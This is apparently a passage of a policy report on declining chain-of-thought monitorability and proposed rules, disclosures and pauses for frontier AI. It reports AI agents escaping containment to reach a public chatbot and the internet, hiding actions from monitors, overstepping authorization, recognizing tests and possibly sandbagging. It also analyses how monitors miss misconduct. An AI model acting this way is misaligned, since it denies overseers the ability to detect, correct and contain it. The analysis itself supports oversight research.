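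A rule like this needs a measure of capability that different companies can share. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, Pachocki suggests perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate its perplexity on a text of N tokens, we take the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next and compute

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

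L is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and the perplexity is e^L. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, L is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

OpenAI measures this on its own internal code. The table gives Pachocki's log-perplexity figures and the perplexities they imply, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

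| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| Model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and that we should expect more surprises at 0.68 to 0.70. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as soon as 2027. Alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is his forecast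 of where new abilities may appear, not a proposed limit.

Measuring perplexity would partly address the critic's worry about timing, because a developer can do it during pretraining, before spending months turning the model into a product. Perplexity is also relevant to monitoring, since Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought as perplexity falls.

OpenAI's essay acknowledges that companies train and test on different data, so nobody knows what score at Google would correspond to 0.76 at OpenAI. It also acknowledges that perplexity has an unknown floor, because all text is somewhat unpredictable. Near that floor, small improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a drop of 0.02 could matter much more than it does today. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't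 think labs' scores are directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy.

A more serious problem is that perplexity misses advances made after pretraining. Reasoning in a chain of thought made models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure this gap using open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so that two years' worth of progress would take about 3.8 years (2 / 0.52). Ivanov is unsure that the result would hold for them, especially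 if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress, and OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations. Combining it with other evaluations seems right, especially for monitoring. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can give a model more control over its written reasoning, so a model could stay well above the agreed perplexity limit while becoming much harder to monitor. Developers might use perplexity to decide when a monitoring test is due, but they would still have to run the test on the finished model.

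### "Beyond a limit"

OpenAI had already made a promise of this sort in Astra's system card, which mentions a "limit" on the decline of monitoring but does not define it. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes Pachocki as also saying at the launch event that OpenAI would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." He did not say what level of monitoring would trigger this.

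OpenAI had plenty of material for setting a limit. The long monitorability section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests under ordinary and adversarial conditions and an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The company warned that if monitorability declined in future generations as it had in Astra, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many forms of misconduct. That warning suggests roughly where a limit might be, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stopping there.

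The November proposals don't fill the gap. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no initial limit and no date, and the November 30 proposal contains no figure for perplexity or monitoring. So nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-6.2 Astra approached or crossed the limit.

OpenAI can point out that it has paused work without publishing a numerical limit. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for safety and security work, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Its rivals could make the same complaint about OpenAI until it publishes the limit.

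### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose the companies did agree on a number, and a developer ran 300 independent trials in which a model attempted serious misconduct and the monitor caught every attempt. If the monitor's true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which is about 0.049 when p is 1%. A monitor that missed more than 1% of attempts would therefore get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so the developer could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate was no higher than about 1%.

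A 1% miss rate would still mean about 100 misses in 10,000 real attempts. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't rule out 100. Whether that is adequate depends on what the monitor is supposed to catch. A company could probably tolerate 100 agents that exaggerated their progress on a task, but a single agent that copied itself out of the company's control could be a disaster.

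If the monitor catches every attempt, the upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that it would miss no more than about one attempt in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials. A single miss among the original 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixed the monitor, it would need new trials to claim the original 1%, because the fix might only have taught the monitor to recognize the old ones.

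New trials are hard to produce because they have to be independent. If the 300 trials were 30 variations on each of ten scenarios, and the monitor either caught every variation of a scenario or missed them all, the developer would have only ten independent results, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 26%. Software can easily generate variations, but somebody still has to think of new kinds of misconduct, which was the critic's point about tests that cover only known behaviors.

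The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real attempts, which is false if the model recognizes tests. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. Suppose such a model made only clumsy attempts whenever it recognized a test. Only about 150 of the 300 trials would then be evidence of its real abilities, and the upper limit would double to 2%, or 200 misses in 10,000. If the model recognized every test, we could learn nothing about the miss rate in real use, even from a perfect score.

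Testers can't simply throw out the trials that the model recognized as tests, because it may not reveal which ones those were. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the original Astra as often aware of evaluations without saying so, and reports that its successor showed more signs of awareness.

Hubinger's test is partly protected against this, because the testers tell the model to attempt the sabotage and don't need to hide that it is a test. But the model could still underperform on purpose, and OpenAI has conceded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing so covertly. Training a model to succeed at the sabotage task should make deliberate underperformance harder to sustain, which is a good reason to keep the stricter form of elicitation that Hubinger expects to abandon.

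## The case for disclosure and outside audits before any ban

The dispute over Astra began with a news report, and outsiders had few other facts to go on. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* inferred the model's likely design from The Information's claim that OpenAI's approach resembled one in an academic paper. Raschka, working from the same reports, thought the reaction was mostly hype. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm. But OpenAI did not publish the details that could have settled the matter. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the company has never categorically confirmed that Astra is a looped transformer.

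It is hard to write a good prohibition on this basis. A legislator who wanted to cap models at GPT-4's depth would need a number that OpenAI has never published. To justify a ban on recurrence, the legislator would want to know whether Astra became harder to monitor because of recurrence or because of its greater intelligence, and Astra's developer holds most of the evidence. A ban aimed at the wrong cause would outlaw a useful design without fixing the problem.

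An unnecessary reporting duty would do much less damage than an unnecessary ban, because companies would have to disclose more but could still build the same systems. Davies and Bearman also expect reporting to assure each company that its competitors are making sacrifices to preserve monitorability too.

### Five indicators

Davies and Bearman's proposal depends on five conditions and has an indicator for each. A model must reason in text and need that text for hard problems. People must be able to read the text, and it must reflect the model's actual computation. A monitor must then catch harmful conduct, and do so better with the chain of thought than by watching actions alone. If one condition fails, the later ones hardly matter.

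| Indicator | What it shows | What the company would provide | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access, with architecture details | Whether the model still reasons in text and needs to | Raw chains of thought and relevant design specifications, for qualified outsiders | 22 for access, 17 for architecture |
| Naturalness | Whether people can follow the text | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | 18 |
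| Faithfulness | Whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several kinds of test | 19 to 20 |
| Detection | How well the monitoring system works | Share of harmful acts that it misses | 19 |
| Uplift | How much the chain of thought helps | Detection rates with actions only, the chain only, and everything | 16 |

Access to raw chains of thought comes first because outsiders can't reproduce the other four results without it. The architecture details guard against false reassurance, since a looped model still writes a chain of thought even if it no longer needs one for much of its work. Davies and Bearman would give access only to governments, accredited researchers and approved evaluators, because raw chains can contain dangerous information and rivals could train on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already read raw chains from several developers'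 internal models under agreed terms. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architecture information highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it worries about leaks.

Researchers would calibrate a language model against human ratings, then use it to grade the text for naturalness. Text with a high grade is easy to follow but could still be false, so faithfulness needs separate tests.

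Those tests have to cover three problems, and no single test catches all of them. A model may reach an answer and then write a justification for it, so testers check whether the text mentions a hint that changed the answer. The text may also give the model room to compute without describing the computation. Testers can alter the text and see whether performance falls, as it should if the model was relying on the words. Finally, the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss, in which case paraphrasing the text should make the model perform worse.

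Uplift is the hardest indicator to interpret. Suppose a monitor that sees only actions catches 60 of 100 harmful acts, and one that also reads the chain of thought catches 90. The uplift is 30 points. If it later falls to 2, the monitors may be catching 88 and 90, which is good news because watching actions now works almost as well. Or they may be catching 60 and 62, which means the chain of thought has become nearly useless for monitoring. Davies and Bearman rightly ask for the underlying rates as well as the aggregate, since we need them to tell these cases apart.

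Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates. Davies scored each from 1 to 5 on how informative it would be, whether a validated method existed, whether outsiders could verify the result, how easily a company could collect it, and how likely companies were to agree. Oliver Guest, his co-author on an earlier version, reviewed the scores, and about ten researchers commented on the leading candidates. Davies and Bearman selected the best candidates for each condition rather than the highest scores overall, so they included uplift, which scored 16, but not a count of real incidents in which monitors failed, which scored 18. They treat close rankings as only indicative because the middle of their scale depends on their own judgment.

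The scoring favors facts that outsiders can check. One rejected candidate indicator was how much pressure training puts on the content of the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman call this the best-documented cause of obfuscation and gave it 5 for informativeness, but only 1 for verifiability and 12 overall. As a result, their indicators would often show that a model had become harder to monitor without showing the cause, which anyone drafting a ban needs to know.

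### What three companies report now

Davies and Bearman compared the indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three got full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. A partial mark usually meant that a company had tested only one area, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or released summaries instead of raw data.

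OpenAI reported uplift as part of a standard model release in March, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers legibility in the form Davies and Bearman want. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each. This is a little generous, since four of the five have been reported only in part. But every company has reported something on every indicator, so the remaining work looks manageable.

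Comparing the companies is harder because they use different tasks and definitions, and mostly run the tests themselves in private. If Anthropic's monitor caught 95% of harmful acts in one set of tests and OpenAI's caught 85% in another, we couldn't say which company's models were easier to monitor. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to the developers, partly so that there is no fixed benchmark to game. That makes their proposal easier to adopt but leaves much of the inconsistency they complain about. They do ask that detection tests cover the same types of threat, and that someone with deeper access repeat the audit.

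### Evidence about designs before they become products

Redwood Research's September proposal is better suited to finding causes. It covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. Outsiders could then compare an opaque prototype with an ordinary one before the company built a product around either. This partly addresses the worry among advocates of an early ban that evidence will come too late.

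Companies would start by reporting the opaque serial depth of these models, ideally as a multiple of the depth of a well-known open model. An outside evaluator would verify the figures. Interviews with employees might be enough for this, without access to the architecture, if staff also had a way to report false statements. Redwood also wants to know whether agents exchange vectors or store shared memories as vectors, since some forms of latent communication add little depth.

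Companies could also compare a model's ability without a chain of thought with its overall ability. Suppose, for illustration, that models have gained 5 points without a chain of thought for every 10 points overall. If a new design gains 10 points overall and 9 without a chain of thought, it is 4 points above the trend. A model that was simply more intelligent should have stayed closer to the trend, so the extra 4 points would suggest that the design or training method caused the difference. We would have learned much more about Astra from published figures like these than from the argument over the word "neuralese".

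Redwood proposes that companies then publish their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check the company's account of them and run their own experiments. They could examine real cases of misconduct to see whether the model wrote down its decision and plan, and how much reasoning it left out. They could also test whether auditors can work out a model's motives, not just detect misconduct.

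Finally, each company would publish a policy identifying the designs it thinks could damage monitorability, the evidence that would change its mind, and how it intends to weigh monitorability against performance. Redwood also wants companies to disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff is devoted to such designs. That might be the best early warning in the proposal, because companies hire people and run experiments long before they have a model to test.

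Redwood acknowledges that companies would have to give up some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it. Its case is weaker on verification. Interviews may be good enough for a figure that informs a scientific debate, but if a legal limit depended on the figure, companies would have more reason to distort it, and evaluators would probably need to inspect the design itself.

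### What existing rules require

American states have begun to require disclosure from frontier developers, but the duties that commentators have highlighted do not specifically cover readable reasoning. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California's SB 53, in force since January, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires frameworks but gives large developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits. Those audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

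A company whose framework names chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard would presumably have to describe that monitoring accurately. This is a much weaker requirement than reporting every model's legibility or uplift on a common scale.

The European Union comes closer to disclosure. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models turns the monitorability reports that Korbak and colleagues requested into a filing to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. The filing gives the regulator information it can use, but it doesn't necessarily inform the public or rival developers.

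The White House accord of September 29 relies on the companies to arrange their own internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. None of its four commitments, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), mentions readable reasoning. The outside evaluator is supposed to determine whether monitoring and detection are "operating as intended." A chain-of-thought monitor could operate as intended even if the text it reads reveals less with each new model.

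The accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the results may be no easier to compare than today's system cards. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31 and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could include the five indicators without any new legislation.

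### What Congress might add

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require much of this. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they followed it.

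Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organization, which would judge whether the framework was good enough and have access to unredacted material at any time. Violations could cost $1 million a day. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it relies on licensed experts instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. This approach is also the best argument for using the bill here, since Congress would not have to define neuralese.

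Some provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bear on readable reasoning, though the summary doesn't mention it. Developers would have to report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that is hard to monitor only because of its design hasn't deceived anyone, so this duty probably wouldn't cover it.

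Under the licensing rules, the government would have to revoke a verifier's license if changes in technology made its methods obsolete. A verifier that depended on reading the chain of thought would therefore have a strong reason to notice when this stopped working and to find another method before it lost its business.

The bill has two important gaps. Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so a company that learned to train a leading model with less computing power could avoid the bill's duties for that model, however opaque its reasoning was. The bill would also stop states from adding substantive duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, so if the federal rules left out monitorability, a state probably couldn't add it.

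A separate Senate bill would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Its sponsors are two Democrats and two Republicans (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Halting development is a different position, although the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Those orders would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding. Poor monitorability alone would probably not qualify as an imminent catastrophic risk.

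### Astra after the disclosure

OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and gave figures in its system card. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes one set of tests in which Astra followed instructions to modify its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor. OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman concede that reputational pressure alone may not be enough to keep models monitorable.

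The disclosure brought pressure. TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* reports that on September 10 Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to explain the risk standards it had used to approve Astra. He wanted the company to stop offering the model if it couldn't show that Astra was monitorable enough to be safe, but a senator's letter can't compel a company to do that.

When OpenAI gave up on launching Astra's successor later that month, it said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The company has thus shown it will withhold a model for bad conduct, but it has not publicly withheld one for having reasoning that was too hard to read.

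Voluntary disclosure also lets the company control what outsiders learn. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports Senator Josh Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the Hugging Face attack. A company that publishes a frank account of its model's problems invites letters like Van Hollen's, while a less candid rival may escape them. That is a good reason to make reporting mandatory. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups went further, arguing that transparency will keep falling short unless the government also sets binding safety standards, and that Congress should let states add to them.

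The coalition is right that publication won't restrain a company willing to accept the criticism. But the disclosures have strengthened the case for any rule that might follow. Google DeepMind has since reported that Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its chain of thought remains legible. We would know much less about whether the decline extended beyond OpenAI if neither company had published its results.

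A law that puts disclosure first should specify when the reporting period ends and what happens if the results are bad. On Redwood's six-month schedule, regulators would have three sets of results within a year of the first report. The law could require regulators to decide then whether to restrict a design, and bar companies from making their models more opaque until that decision. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national rules with testing standards and independent assessments, so it would have trouble objecting to the principle. Advocates of an immediate ban could still object that a year is long enough for a company to build its next generation of models around the design under review.

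## The case for halting frontier development until oversight works

A company can follow every disclosure rule and still train a model that nobody knows how to monitor. Supporters of a halt think the company shouldn't be allowed to train that model. If OpenAI is right that Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it was more intelligent, the next model will probably be harder still, whatever its design. The dependable remedy would be to stop making models more capable until developers have another way to oversee them.

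A halt would also cover the months before a model is finished. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule that covered only deployment might have applied too late. A strict monitoring test could have much the same effect as a halt, because companies would have little reason to train models that were bound to fail it. But a company subject only to a test may build the model before finding out whether it passes, whereas a halt would make the company wait until there was good reason to think its monitors could handle the model.

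Not everyone who agrees that oversight is a problem supports a halt. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who says oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Her institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers.

### Halting now or halting when monitoring fails

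Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to halt advanced AI development now. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced.

Zvi Mowshowitz would halt frontier development if monitoring fails. He thinks developers should already trust their monitors much less than they did, but he doesn't think monitoring is finished, and he wants to fight to preserve it, with rules if necessary. If the decline in monitoring comes entirely from growing capability, he doubts chain-of-thought monitoring will survive another year without some way to improve it.

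The leading companies have made conditional promises too. Altman said in August that OpenAI had always planned to act if capabilities outstripped its work on safety and alignment, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, although he also wrote on November 30 that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

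A conditional halt is attractive because it disrupts development little while monitoring works, but a company can mistake a failing monitor for an improvement in its models' behavior. Suppose a company's agents break its rules 100 times a month and the monitor catches 90 of the violations. The next model breaks the rules just as often, but the monitor catches only 40. The company sees reported violations fall by more than half and may conclude that the new model behaves better. To find out what happened, it would have to plant violations and count how many the monitor missed.

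A promise to halt when monitoring fails needs a published trigger, and OpenAI still hasn't put a number on its "limit." The company would also have to keep its promise when it had the most to lose by stopping. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to go public, although OpenAI said it would hold off this year while it worked on safety.

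People who want to halt development now have to justify stopping while monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning still catch a good deal of misconduct, but they don't have to identify when that monitoring will fail.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. The ban and the pause would affect concealed reasoning differently, because only the pause is supposed to end.

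In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar write that the pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies could then resume work under close supervision. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that they would need a federal charter and would have to open their offices, staff and computer systems to regulators. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it.

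These conditions concern the government's readiness to regulate and don't require any progress in understanding or monitoring AI. A president who disliked the pause could appoint officials to write weak rules quickly, and development would resume even if monitoring hadn't improved. Or the Senate could refuse to confirm the agency's leaders, and the pause might continue long after researchers had solved the problem. The sponsors' summary doesn't mention readable reasoning, so the new agency would have to decide whether its rules should protect it.

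The bill deals with deception more directly. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," which Roll Call describes as including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Scripps News describes a ban on models that try to deceive people or escape oversight. Any model that can play a bluffing game has some capacity to deceive, so a ban on the capacity could cover nearly every capable chatbot. A ban on attempts would be narrower, but regulators would need to detect those attempts, which concealed reasoning makes difficult. Neither version clearly covers an honest model whose reasoning nobody can read.

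The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. This assumes someone can tell when a capability is gone. OpenAI has conceded that it probably couldn't catch Astra deliberately underperforming on a test, so a model might seem to have lost an ability it still has.

The ban on superintelligence has a similar definition problem. It covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to match human performance. A regulator could argue that the best current models already match people across a broad range of tasks, although Casar said, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*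 points out that officials would have to decide when broad improvement had become unacceptable.

Individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders compares to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the summary calls the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk (2026) explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to their business. They might also have to surrender their technology for destruction. Because these penalties are so severe, Congress would need much clearer definitions than the summary provides.

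Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sanders plans to revive it in January, when Democrats take over Congress with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. But Trump has said he won't stifle the technology's growth. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

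### A limit on speed

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from December 2026, would let the government slow development without necessarily stopping it. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote it, and Maloy's support makes it bipartisan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards and testing, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. CAISI could also limit the inputs to development, presumably including computing power, and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight."

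Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would therefore cover the internal uses that Hubinger worries about, and CAISI could slow the next round of training if models became harder to monitor.

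Whether limiting the pace of development is enough depends on how quickly oversight improves. Suppose, in invented units, that capabilities rise by 10 points a year, the level developers can safely oversee rises by 4, and capabilities are already 8 points above that level. If capability growth were limited to 5 points a year, the gap would still widen, but more slowly. A limit of 2 points would close it in 8 / (4 − 2) = 4 years, and a complete halt would close it in two.

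The comparison favors a halt only if oversight keeps improving at the same rate during it. It might not, because safety research depends partly on studying the latest models and partly on money from selling them. Oversight and capability also have no common scale, so CAISI would have to choose a number using measures such as perplexity, which misses much of the progress companies make after pretraining.

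Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Under the invented figures, the gap would grow by another 9 points before the limits began.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act. None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws, so a state could add its own protection for readable reasoning if Congress left it out.

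Amodei's November proposal would also limit the speed of development, possibly by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He said Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Such a wait gives people time to examine a model, but a fixed period can end before they understand what they have found.

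### OpenAI's September pause

Sanders's office complained on September 3 that AI companies had taken no meaningful steps to back up their promises to stop. This was a little unfair to OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August while the company tested its safeguards on a smaller scale and gathered more evidence of alignment.

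OpenAI used the time to strengthen its isolation of untrusted code and extend its monitoring. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a suspected violation, and estimated that the monitoring would add 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI announced these changes on August 18. On September 20, an agent it was testing got around the new restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

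OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for the second time in less than three months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes Micah Carroll as saying that the company had also stopped running these models altogether. The company promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had made further attempts to break its own defenses.

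Teams of AI agents made those attempts, finding previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened network access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned this on October 23.

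OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a weak assurance about agents that had just discovered unknown flaws in the company's software. OpenAI's reported conditions for resuming also concerned containment, and didn't require the models' reasoning to become easier to read.

OpenAI decided for itself when it had met those conditions. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that their separate review earlier in 2026 had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

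Even a pause this short is worthwhile. It shows that a leading company can stop for safety without waiting for its competitors, and the search for flaws probably prevented some further escapes. But OpenAI had also thought its August improvements were good enough to resume work, and it learned they weren't about a month after announcing them. This should worry any government that plans to rely on a company's judgment that oversight works.

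### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have twice stopped a class of experiments over safety and later resumed it. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and another would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading.

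About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and in effect lifted the moratorium that scientists had imposed on themselves. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, but they continued to defer the most hazardous experiments. They still had little direct evidence about the hazards, so they relied mainly on containment, including secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive outside. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines.

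The second pause began in October 2014, after several accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

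Officials commissioned a large study of the risks and benefits, and a federal advisory board made its recommendations in 2016. The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, once its parent department had adopted a process for reviewing proposed experiments one by one. Scientists still disagreed about how dangerous the research was. Trump ordered another pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025.

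The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act resembles the 2014 pause because both make the restart depend on a review process. OpenAI's September pause was closer to Asilomar, where the people doing the work decided they could contain it. But the biologists at Asilomar discussed their conditions in public, with researchers from many institutions and countries, while OpenAI made its decision alone.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Both biological pauses covered a small class of experiments, and most biologists could continue other work, so the pauses are a better model for a ban on full recurrence than for a halt to all frontier development. The US government could also stop much of the gain-of-function research by withholding funding, whereas private investors and customers pay for frontier AI. The recombinant DNA industry barely existed in 1974, so few companies stood to lose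 billions of dollars if the research didn't resume.

Containment is also harder with AI than with weakened bacteria, because AI agents have searched the systems containing them for software flaws and have behaved differently because they recognized a safety test. Asilomar shows that people can safely resume some research before they fully understand it, but only if they have good reason to trust the containment.

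### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

Amodei objects to a pause partly because people would lose the benefits of advanced AI. It might cure diseases, and some patients would die waiting for cures that came a year late. Casar replies that the bill wouldn't stop all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs too. People could keep using approved systems while companies delayed their successors, so the harm from a temporary halt would come mainly from that delay.

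Suppose that every year of more advanced AI is equally valuable and that a catastrophe would destroy 100 such years. A one-year halt gives up one year of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Amodei said last year that there was a one-in-four chance that AI's future would go very badly. If he meant a catastrophe of this size, a one-year halt would be worthwhile if it removed more than a twenty-fifth of that risk.

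Altman told the UN Security Council in September that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would be unacceptable. But someone who believed the risk was that low couldn't justify a one-year halt on these figures, because even eliminating the risk would lower the probability of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who cared about many more than 100 future years might still support the halt. Anyone weighing a halt also has to estimate how much it would reduce the risk, which could be close to zero if nobody used the year to improve oversight.

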